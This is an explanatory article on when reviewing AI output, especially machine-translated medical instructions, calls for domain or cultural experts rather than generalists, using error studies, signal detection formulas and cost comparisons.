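# When Reviewing AI Output Requires Domain or Cultural Expertise

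## What reviewers of machine output check, and who they are

Human-in-the-loop review is the practice of having a person check, correct or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Hospitals do this with translated instructions for patients, software firms with generated code, and publishers with machine translations of books. The term covers reviewers with any level of knowledge. In expert-in-the-loop review, the reviewer has the domain, language or cultural knowledge that the content requires. A generalist reviewer is a careful, literate person without special knowledge of the subject or the audience. Experts are expensive and scarce, so it is important to know where a generalist would catch the same errors and where neither would.

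Much depends on who reviews the output. In an invented example, a hospital's translation system produces this line in German for a 70-year-old patient going home after surgery: "Nimm alle vier Stunden eine Tablette Paracetamol 1000 mg mit einem Glas Wasser." In English, this means "Take one 1,000 mg paracetamol tablet every four hours with a glass of water." The doctor had ordered one every six hours.

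A proofreader with excellent German who saw only this line would pass it, since the spelling, grammar and word order are all fine. A clinician who reads German would object to the interval, because six tablets a day make 6 grams and the usual adult limit is 4. The patient may notice nothing odd about the dose but will notice *Nimm*, the imperative that Germans use with children, friends and family. Many older readers would find it rude from a hospital and expect *Nehmen Sie*. The clinician, who is looking for clinical faults, could easily overlook the form of address.

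### Fluency, accuracy and cultural fit

Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is, and a reviewer can judge it from the text alone. Accuracy, which translation researchers also call "adequacy", is whether a text is true or faithful to its source. To judge it, the reviewer needs the source, the facts or both. Cultural fit is whether the tone, references, conventions and implications suit the intended audience. Judging it takes knowledge of that audience, which people usually get by belonging to it or living among its members.

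A reviewer who knows the facts can still miss an error without the source. If the system had written "every eight hours", a clinician without the doctor's order would have no reason to object, because eight hours is an ordinary interval. A translator who compares the two texts will also pass a dangerous dose if the doctor's order was itself wrong, because the texts will agree.

Evaluators separated fluency from accuracy before any current system existed. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), part of a report on machine translation by the US advisory committee ALPAC, John Carroll had 36 raters score English translations of a Russian book. They rated intelligibility without looking at the original, then rated fidelity indirectly by judging how much the original added to what they had understood. Half of them knew no Russian and used a careful English translation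 in place of the original. Carroll treated intelligibility and fidelity as independent in principle, but their averages were almost perfectly correlated. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the three machine translations scored between 4.73 and 5.72, and the human ones between 7.36 and 8.30. A reader without Russian could therefore tell which translations to distrust by how badly they read.

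Clear language is no longer a safe sign that a translation is accurate. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) gave Bengali- and Sylheti-speaking adults in London either a machine translation or a professional translation of a booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer. Independent assessors found 11 critical errors in the machine version and one in the professional version. For example, the English said that the medicine would kill as many myeloma cells as possible, but the machine version told the patient to kill them. Yet the two groups of readers did not differ in how clear they found the language. This comparison is not very sensitive, because only about 16% of all the readers correctly answered both a question about the main goal of the treatment and one about whether the medicines could cure the disease, and people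 who struggle to understand either version may not notice small differences in clarity.

Rough prose can mislead as well. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, had professional translators at a Seattle children's hospital score 148 sections of real instructions on five-point scales. The machine's Spanish was less fluent than the professionals' (3.82 against 4.20) but about as adequate (4.61 against 4.70). Its Somali scored only 2.08 for fluency and 2.59 for adequacy. A reviewer who took awkward prose as a sign of poor translation would have been right about the Somali but would mostly have wasted time on the Spanish. The instructions date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems may well do better.

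Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which reviewers mark each translation error with a category and a severity, also separates accuracy from fluency. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) gives the example of a translation that tells the user to push a button when the source says not to, which is an accuracy error however well it reads. It also warns that the distinction is far from clear-cut, citing a Croatian translation in which a singular "website" appears with a plural verb. This looks like a grammar error, but the English source has "websites", so it counts as an accuracy error because MQM gives accuracy precedence when the source contains the missing information.

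Forms of address are also hard to classify. MQM lists inappropriately informal pronouns under fluency, which works if somebody has already specified how formal the text should be. But somebody who knows the readers has to write that specification (*Nimm* would be fine in a leaflet for teenagers), so form of address belongs here with cultural fit. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, likewise scored formality on a separate scale.

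Machines easily make such errors when translating from English, which has no grammatical honorifics. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that English-to-Japanese systems often produce translations that are too casual or misuse honorific speech. *LoCar* (2026) tested in-car assistants and found that models often mixed up *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, two Korean speech levels that are both polite.

Cultural fit also covers whether the audience will understand the words, which a bilingual dictionary cannot always settle. *PPI in LifeMap-QUEST* describes preparing videos for a clinical study. Members of the public who advised the researchers doubted that many Gujarati speakers would know the word "treadmill" and suggested "walking machine". They also worried that the word chosen for "vest" would mean more to one generation than another. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*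 reports a small pilot of translations by the model Claude Sonnet, in which reviewers flagged only one case, because of regional differences in Spanish vocabulary.

### What "expert" runs together

People use "expert" to describe at least four kinds of knowledge or skill. Domain knowledge is enough training in a subject to judge whether a statement is right. Command of the language is the ability to read the text, and any source, precisely. Cultural knowledge is knowing how a particular audience will understand and receive a text. Reviewing skill is the ability to find and explain faults in someone else's work.

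Writers use "expert" for people with different kinds of knowledge, often without noting the difference. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on "non-experts" to label data, and recommends native speakers for culturally nuanced material and subject specialists for scientific material. Both recommendations are sensible, but a cardiologist and a native speaker of Javanese have different expertise and can't replace each other.

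The translation industry divides checking into separate tasks. ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), the field's international vocabulary, defines three of them, and none of the definitions mentions the readers. "Revision" means examining a translation against its source for linguistic accuracy and faithfulness. "Review", in ISO's narrower sense, means examining the translated text alone for accuracy in its domain. To "proofread" means to examine and correct the final text before it goes to the client.

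A person can have any one of the four competences and lack another. The translators at the Seattle hospital knew both languages thoroughly but could not always tell whether an error mattered clinically, so Martos and colleagues passed those cases to pairs of pediatricians. Translators may also lack knowledge of the audience. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* used certified translators as judges and lists as a limitation that they were better educated and more literate than most of the patients, so they might find sentences clear that patients would not. The study did not test this possibility.

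Reviewing with domain knowledge but no cultural knowledge can lead to good answers being marked wrong. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes an evaluation of a chatbot that gave sexual and reproductive health information to Indian women. The evaluators graded it with HealthBench, a medical test whose rubrics reflect Western clinical norms, and culturally appropriate answers were repeatedly marked wrong. Some dietary guidance lost marks because it did not match a list of fish on the US market, and advice on breastfeeding failed because it left out US federal law. These answers were not medical mistakes in the ordinary sense, but they were graded against standards meant for patients in another country.

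Subject knowledge can sometimes partly make up for not knowing the source language. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, recount a 2014 experiment in which a subject specialist corrected machine translations without seeing the source. The specialist confidently corrected 87% of the sentences, and 96% of those corrections proved appropriate in a bilingual check.

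Skill at reviewing is the easiest of the four to take for granted. Winata and colleagues had specialists in fields such as machine learning and speech technology record facts about 100 conference papers, and a second specialist then checked each record. When the team rechecked 100 data points with the help of a language model's output, 26% were still wrong. The specialists knew the field and the answers were in the papers, but they had overlooked details such as whether humans or a model had produced a set of labels. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, can add to such lapses, but it cannot be the main explanation here because people had written the records.

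Setting criteria for other reviewers is even harder. The domain experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) struggled when developers asked them to help design the criteria for an LLM judge, a large language model that grades an AI system's output. They began to understand the task only after they saw sample scores with the judge's explanations. A job title or degree is therefore weak evidence that someone can review, and laws that define a qualified reviewer use their own tests.

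### Two uses of "expert-in-the-loop"

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A required sign-off counts, however routine it has become. If the output goes ahead by default but a person has the power to stop it, that person is "on the loop". Neither position guarantees competence. As the marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec points out, a summer intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box and a specialist of 20 years who spends 45 minutes on a hard decision are both humans in the loop.

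Even with "expert" added, people use "human in the loop" for two different jobs. One is approving individual outputs. IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* gives the example of Billups, an outdoor advertising company whose AI tool generates billboard mock-ups. The company's technology chief says that a mock-up showing a Nike advertisement in a non-sporting setting would be wrong by default, and that staff might know this when the AI would not.

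The other job is to write the standards that other people or models use to grade the outputs. Bhavsar, in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, reserves "expert-in-the-loop" for this: experts write rubrics, label samples and calibrate LLM judges, but need not look at each output. Bhavsar works for Galileo, which sells evaluation software, so the article shows how people in the trade use the phrase but is weak evidence that the method works. Research on the method includes *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which reports that a small amount of expert input, concentrated on difficult cases, helped models revise the codebook they used for labelling data. The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had written by hand.

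Under Baum and Laux's definition, an expert who only sets standards is not in the loop. They call this role "anticipatory" because it shapes in advance what the system may do and does not intervene in individual decisions. A mistake in setting standards also spreads further than a mistake in checking one output. A clinician who misjudges one instruction lets one bad instruction through, whereas the fish list in the Indian case lowered the chatbot's score wherever the rubric applied. From here on, expert-in-the-loop review means that an expert checks individual outputs before they take effect, unless the text says otherwise.

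### Visible errors, comparison errors and omissions

Whether a reviewer can find an error depends partly on where the evidence of it lies. A visible error is one that a careful, literate reader can find in the text alone. For example, a reader wouldn't need medical training to query a translated instruction in the Seattle study that told patients to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English said "sensation".

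A comparison error reads well, and a reviewer can find it only by checking the text against something outside it, such as the source, the facts or the audience's habits. Another of the Seattle translations told parents to check that the "test tube" was in the right place before each feeding. The original English referred to a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. A generalist might hesitate over the phrase or take it for hospital jargon. A nurse would see the problem immediately, because nurses already know which tube is used for feeding. Expertise often turns comparison errors into visible ones in this way. The study's scoring guide puts the test tube error in the most harmful category and the poetry error, which everyone would notice, one category lower.

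Comparison errors were rare in one study. Picinini and Castilho had four professional translators mark errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the source and a week later with it. Of 333 errors, they classed 325 as detectable from the Portuguese alone. Many of these were clear from context. For example, one system used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room. In one of the other eight, a mountain ridge was "steep" in English and "incredible" in Portuguese, which no reader could have caught without the original.

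The 98% figure is probably near the top of the range. The texts were travel reviews and eBay help pages, which are not difficult. The reviewers were professionals who knew English and could often guess the original wording behind an odd phrase, as when the Portuguese for a hotel guest appeared in instructions for buying "as a guest". The count also excludes errors that all four missed even with the source. In one system's texts, one translator marked 6 errors without the source and 17 with it. Six of the eight errors that needed the source were major.

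Omissions are harder for the reviewer to catch, because they leave nothing on the page to notice. One of the eBay passages said that buyers can usually purchase cheaper items without an account but need one to bid in an auction. The translation dropped the sentence about auctions, and the rest was fluent and correct. In Seattle, an asthma plan for days when a child feels unwell lost the sentence about taking rescue and controller medicines.

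The problem also occurs outside translation. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had changed several medicines, including replacing atenolol with metoprolol. A model given only basic instructions wrote discharge advice with no medication information at all, a gap large enough that a clinician could well notice it. A model given more detailed instructions did better and included the new metoprolol, but it left out the explicit instruction to stop atenolol. This omission is harder to catch because the advice has a passage on medicines and everything in it is correct, yet a patient who follows it may go on taking two drugs of the same class. To find the omission, a reviewer has to start from the doctor's record and look for each item in the output, because even an expert can't find missing information by reading the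 output alone.

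## How to work out what a reviewer adds

A clinician needs several minutes to compare an output with a doctor's record line by line, and usually the output is fine. Whether the check is worth paying for depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how much damage those errors would have done. A short formula combines these quantities and shows when an expert is worth more than a generalist.

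### The value of one review

The value of having somebody review one item is:

V = p·d·g·L − (1 − p)·f·C − k

The first part is the gain. The error rate, p, is the share of items that are faulty before review, and the detection rate, d, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer notices. The chance that somebody then fixes a noticed error correctly is g, and L is the loss avoided by fixing it, such as the cost of treating a patient for an overdose.

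The second part is the harm review does to good work. A share 1 − p of the items is sound, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of those that the reviewer wrongly flags or changes. C is the harm from each false alarm, which may be delay, rework or an error introduced into a correct sentence. Finally, k is the cost of reviewing an item, which the organisation pays for every item, faulty or not.

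The formula adapts one from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) calculate the value of a decision rule from four outcomes (detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability and adding the results. Without review, every faulty item is a miss and every sound item is a correct rejection, meaning it is left alone. Subtracting the value of that case leaves two terms. L is the payoff of a detection minus that of a miss, and C is the payoff of a correct rejection minus that of a false alarm. The fix rate g and the cost k are additions that adapt the formula to review.

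The fix rate matters as much as the detection rate because the share of errors corrected is the product of the two. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which an AI flags suspicious food-assistance cases in the US and staff correct them. Both rates start at 80%, and failed corrections still use up staff time. With AI-flagged review alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if either rate falls to 60%, and 21 do if either rises to 100%.

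*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data extracted by machine from financial documents. Review pays only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. A $2 check must therefore lower that chance by more than 4 percentage points if an error costs $50, but by only 0.04 points if it costs $5,000, so no single confidence threshold will suit both cases.

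### When an expert is worth the extra cost

Writing the formula once for an expert (E) and once for a generalist (G), and subtracting, shows that the expert is the better choice when:

p·L·(d_E·g_E − d_G·g_G) + (1 − p)·C·(f_G − f_E) > k_E − k_G

The left side is the losses that the expert's extra fixes prevent, plus the savings from any false alarms the expert avoids. The right side is the extra cost of the expert.

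Suppose that 5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong. A generalist catches 30% of the errors and costs $2 per item, while an expert catches 70% and costs $15. Suppose also that every caught error is fixed correctly and that both reviewers raise the same number of false alarms, so neither factor changes the comparison. On average, the expert catches one more error than the generalist in every 50 items (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per item). Fifty expert reviews cost $650 more than fifty generalist reviews, so the expert is worth the extra cost when an average error costs more than $650. If the AI improves and only 1% of its outputs are wrong, it takes 250 items to catch one more error, and the threshold rises to $3,250.

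For cheap enough errors, nobody should review at all. If there are no false alarms, the best choice depends on the loss from an average error as follows:

| Best choice | 5% of items faulty | 1% of items faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No review | below $133 | below $667 |
| Generalist | $133 to $650 | $667 to $3,250 |
| Expert | above $650 | above $3,250 |

Some errors remain even after expert review. Of 1,000 items at the 5% rate, 50 are faulty. The generalist catches 15 and approves the other 985, of which 35 (about 3.6%) are wrong. The expert catches 35 and approves the other 965, of which 15 (about 1.6%) are wrong.

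These detection rates are assumptions. An organisation has to measure the real ones, even for physicians, for instance by planting known errors in the queue. The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the generalist can correctly fix only half of the errors they notice, perhaps because they can see that a dose looks odd but don't know the right one, the threshold at the 5% rate falls from $650 to about $473.

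An overall detection rate can also mislead when errors differ in cost. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's translated instructions contain a dosing error costing $5,000 and another 4% contain a rude form of address costing $20. A native speaker without medical training catches 10% of the dosing errors and 90% of the rude forms of address. A clinician catches 80% of the dosing errors and 30% of the rude forms of address. The native speaker catches 74% of all the errors and the clinician 40%, yet the clinician prevents about $40 of loss per translated instruction and the native speaker less than $6. It is better to calculate the gain for each type of error separately and add up the results.

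### Ability to tell good from bad, and readiness to flag

A reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well somebody can tell faulty items from sound ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

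criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag.

Suppose the two reviewers in the example each wrongly flag 5% of sound items. The generalist's d′ is then 1.12 and the expert's is 2.17. If a manager told the generalist to be more suspicious, the generalist could reach the expert's 70% detection rate. But the generalist's ability to tell sound items from faulty ones (d′) would be the same, so they would wrongly flag about 28% of the sound items. In a batch of 1,000 items with 50 faulty, false alarms would rise from about 48 to about 262.

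This may still be cheaper than using the expert, who costs $13 more per item. The extra false alarms cost less than that if each one costs under about $61. A false alarm that a colleague can dismiss in two minutes costs much less than $61, while one that delays a patient's discharge probably costs more. This approach does not work for errors that the generalist cannot see at all, because with a d′ of zero they would have to flag 70% of all items to catch 70% of the errors.

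How readily a reviewer should flag items depends on the stakes. If flagged errors are always fixed correctly, a reviewer should flag an item whenever the chance that it is faulty exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the cost of a false alarm and L is the loss from a missed error. With a $20 false alarm and a $650 loss, the threshold is only about 3%, so a good reviewer will flag many items that they think are probably fine.

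Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how an accuracy score can hide a change in the criterion. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence stayed the same, but the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation became more detailed. When customer reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% as the detail increased. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, although the models caught almost every error throughout and their sensitivity did not fall. Accuracy fell because the models flagged errors more readily, so a model better at spotting errors would not have solved the problem.

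Chen and colleagues calculate that this extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Half of the items in their experiment were faulty. If only 5% were faulty and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, the ratio would have to be about 285. The experiment used no human reviewers, and the evidence of each error was always on the screen, so it does not show how anyone would handle errors without visible evidence.

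### Detection takes time

A reviewer's detection rate also depends on how long they look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes for an expert and 20 for a generalist (assumed figures), the expert finds 63% of the errors in five minutes and the generalist finds 22%. With only one minute per item, the expert finds 18%, fewer than the generalist finds in five.

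A reviewer who weighs time against damage stops when another minute of checking would prevent less than a minute's worth of loss. Lijo derives from this rule that, as long as checking is worthwhile at all, a better AI shortens the checks but does not change the share of outputs that still contain an error afterwards. Fewer errors escape when they are quicker to find. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and with other curves that share changes as the AI improves.

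In Lijo's example, checking a draft takes 5 minutes (κ), a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes. Checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, but a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. If more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer thinks the rate is a tenth of what it is, they save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped errors are counted.

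### A second reviewer who misses the same errors

A second reviewer's value depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch. If generalists each catch 30% of errors and miss them independently, two together catch 51% and four catch 76%. Four generalists at $2 each would then beat the $15 expert. But four proofreaders without medical training will all pass a fluent instruction to take paracetamol every four hours instead of every six, so having four rather than one doesn't help catch that error. Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of the sound items, independently of the others, the four together would wrongly flag about 19%.

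Experts miss the same things too. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's opinion. Of 866 cancers, the first reader found 616, or 71%. If the second reader was equally good and missed cancers independently, the two together should have found about 92%, but they found 698, or 81%. The second reader caught only about a third of the cancers the first had missed, and added 530 false alarms, more than six for each extra cancer. The 866 include cancers that came to light between screenings, some of which may not have been visible on the mammogram for any reader to find.

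A second reader can help more if they have different knowledge from the first. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, pairing eight radiologists and having them settle disagreements raised average sensitivity only from 63.9% to 68.6%. The group's two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found.

AI reviewers have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that a panel of n judges is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten LLM judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent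 to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more similar errors.

What a reviewer adds varies by task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found that AI systems with similar detection rates often caught different errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. But using a different model can't supply missing information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a different model reviewing AI-written code without a specification is still comparing code with code, so it can't determine what the program was supposed to do.

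### When expertise adds nothing

An expert is no more likely than a generalist to catch an error that both can see equally well, such as the "changes in poetry" in the Seattle instructions, or one that neither can see, such as a wrong but ordinary dosing interval shown without the doctor's order. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are accessible from whether the person can detect them. Expertise improves only the ability to detect them, so giving a generalist the doctor's order may help more than replacing them with a specialist who doesn't have it.

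Sometimes the first reviewer is good enough. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, compared 46 studies of second readings. In one, specialist neuroradiologists reread 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors. In another, paediatric radiologists had major disagreements with 22% of the original readings of 773 cases referred to a children's hospital, and when a final diagnosis was available, the specialist's reading was more accurate 90% of the time. If a specialist reading cost $50, it would cost about $13,500 to find each significant error in the head scans and roughly $230 to find each major disagreement in the children's cases. The referred cases were probably harder, and some of the disagreements will not have been errors.

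A test, a calculation or a lookup can find many errors without a reviewer's judgement. For the paracetamol instruction, a program can compare the daily total with the usual limit, or the interval with the one in the doctor's order. Somebody with medical knowledge has to choose the limit, but only once. *The Checking Problem* (2026) recommends two similar checks for AI used by regulated firms: confirming that the cited passages exist, and running the same input three times to see whether the answers agree. Both take almost no effort, but neither proves that an answer is right, since a real passage may not support the claim and a model can repeat the same mistake.

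Cheap checks also change the expert's value. If they remove four-fifths of the errors in the worked example, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the threshold for using the expert rises from $650 to $3,250. But the remaining errors may be ones a generalist can't see. If the generalist catches none of them, the only alternative to the expert is no review, and an expert who still catches 70% is worth the full $15 when an average error costs more than about $2,140.

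### When review does harm

Review can make the output worse even if the reviewer works for free. This happens when the losses from false alarms exceed the losses that the fixes prevent:

(1 − p)·f·C > p·d·g·L

Suppose that wrongly changing a sound item does as much damage as leaving an error in. If 5% of items are faulty, an expert who fixes 70% of them does net harm if they spoil more than about 3.7% of the sound ones. If only 1% are faulty, the limit is about 0.7%. Reviewers therefore need to be more careful about what they change as the AI improves, because they have fewer errors to fix.

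False alarms do less damage when the reviewer can only flag text for a second look than when the reviewer can rewrite it. A generalist who suspects a technical term is wrong can safely query it, but may do harm by replacing it with something more natural-sounding.

### What experiments on people and AI show

The largest body of evidence on whether people improve AI output comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), a measure unrelated to the fix rate above. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

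Combining people and AI beat either alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This resembles review, although the participants were mostly choosing between a few options, not looking for faults in a finished text.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show that a reviewer can lower or raise accuracy. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so giving a person the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points compared with using the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice. That is 17 points better than the AI alone, which was wrong in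 27% of cases, so the participants must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, but they did not test this explanation.

The results fit the formula, but they offer little help in choosing between an expert and a generalist. The type of participant made no significant difference to whether a human and an AI together beat the better of the two alone, and the experiments varied widely. The loss may also reflect how researchers set up the experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found tentative signs of better results where participants learned whether their answers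 were right.

The loss also appears in newer studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find experiments in which people worked with generative AI and to combine the results. Almost none of these experiments were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included AI working alone. In those, the combination fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and warn that the experiments that tested AI alone may not be typical.

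Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Still, the formula would predict it if each person works only on the errors they can see. For example, a native speaker who checks only the form of address can correct *Nimm* without any risk of changing a correct dose.

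## Translated text: what crowd workers, bilinguals and professional translators find

The detection rates in the worked examples above were assumptions. Machine translation is one of the few fields where researchers have come close to measuring real rates, by having different kinds of people mark errors in the same texts. Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, usually without training in translation. The bilinguals in these studies know both languages well but need not have trained or worked as translators. Much of the data comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a competition between translation systems and has people judge the results. The judges rate translations or mark errors but do not correct them, so the studies provide evidence about detection and false alarms but not about whether someone then fixes the errors properly.

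### How MQM turns marked errors into a score

Professional translators in these studies mostly work with some form of MQM. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out the version that later WMT research builds on. The reviewer reads the translation next to its source, in document order, one segment (a sentence or a few sentences) at a time. For each error they do three things:

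1. Highlight the words affected, called the span. If the translation has left something out, they highlight the missing words in the source.
2. Choose a category, such as mistranslation (under accuracy) or grammar (under fluency).
3. Choose a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or sits in a prominent place. A minor error is one that the reader would notice but that would not mislead them. "Neutral" is for matters of taste and costs nothing.

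A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, the reviewer marks all of it as a "non-translation", which adds 25. Reviewers mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

In an invented example, a German museum's website has the sentence "Das Museum ist montags geschlossen, aber Karten sind weiterhin online zu kaufen" (the museum is closed on Mondays, but tickets are still on sale online). A system translates it as "The museum is closed on Sundays , but tickets are still to buy online." The reviewer marks "Sundays" as a major mistranslation (5 points), "are still to buy" as a minor grammar error (1 point) and the space before the comma as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. Somebody who saw only the English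 would catch just the last two errors and score the sentence 1.1.

Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors after trying every weight from 1 to 10, because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished the systems. The general MQM guidelines suggest 10 for a major error and 100 for a "critical" one, but the team dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing systems on news articles, but they don't measure harm, since a wrong closing day and a wrong dose would both count for 5 points.

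### Crowd workers are more generous

Freitag and colleagues applied this scheme to translations from the 2020 WMT competition. They used 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each in ten versions, some by human translators. Six professional translators per language pair marked the translations, with three assigned to each segment.

For Chinese to English, a human translation came last out of nine in the official WMT ranking, which relied on crowd workers. The professionals ranked the same translation second out of ten, behind another human translation that the official evaluation had not rated. They gave the second-ranked translation 3.62 error points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation.

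The low ranking could have come from the method rather than the crowd workers, because the two groups did different jobs. The crowd workers never saw the Chinese. They compared each translation with an English reference translation, which can lead people to mark down a correct translation because it is worded differently.

In a further comparison in the same study, new crowd workers and six other professionals rated the same translations on the same 0 to 6 scale, and this time both groups saw the source. The crowd still ranked that human translation seventh, while the professionals again ranked it second. The crowd's average scores for the ten versions all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so tiny differences determined its ranking. The lack of a source therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, although the study describes these crowd workers only as native English speakers, and some may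 not have read Chinese well.

For English-German, on the same 0 to 6 scale, crowd workers gave the best human translation 5.31 and the weakest machine translation 4.85, while professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.32. The two groups rated the best translation about equally, but the crowd rated the worst one much higher. This pattern fits crowd workers missing many of the errors, because general leniency would have raised both scores by similar amounts.

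Reviewers can also mark down good work. One of the German versions was a human translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could while keeping it correct. The professionals rated it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Lack of training may not be the only reason for the low ranking, because judges in the official WMT evaluation ranked the reworded version last of the ten. For this language pair, those judges were a mix of researchers and translators who could see the English source.

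*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2017 comparison by Castilho and others that covered 11 languages. Crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did for both fluency and accuracy, and changed very little when asked to correct them. The suggested explanation was that people without translation training tend to accept a sentence that is hard to fix. While the project was under way, Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017) described plans to screen the crowd with test questions and have experts check 5% to 10% of the work, so ordinary quality control may not have been enough to remove the leniency.

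In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues re-examined Microsoft's claim that its Chinese-English system had matched human translators. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked human, Microsoft and Google translations of 299 sentences, with the Chinese source on screen. The professionals ranked the human translations clearly ahead of Microsoft's. The researchers also preferred the human translations, but their margin was about a third as large and not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the researchers.

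Everyone in that experiment did the same task, so it avoids the problem with the reference translation. But it had only five judges, and the groups differed in more than training. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, whereas one of the professionals was a native English speaker. Some of the difference between the groups may come from command of English rather than skill in translation.

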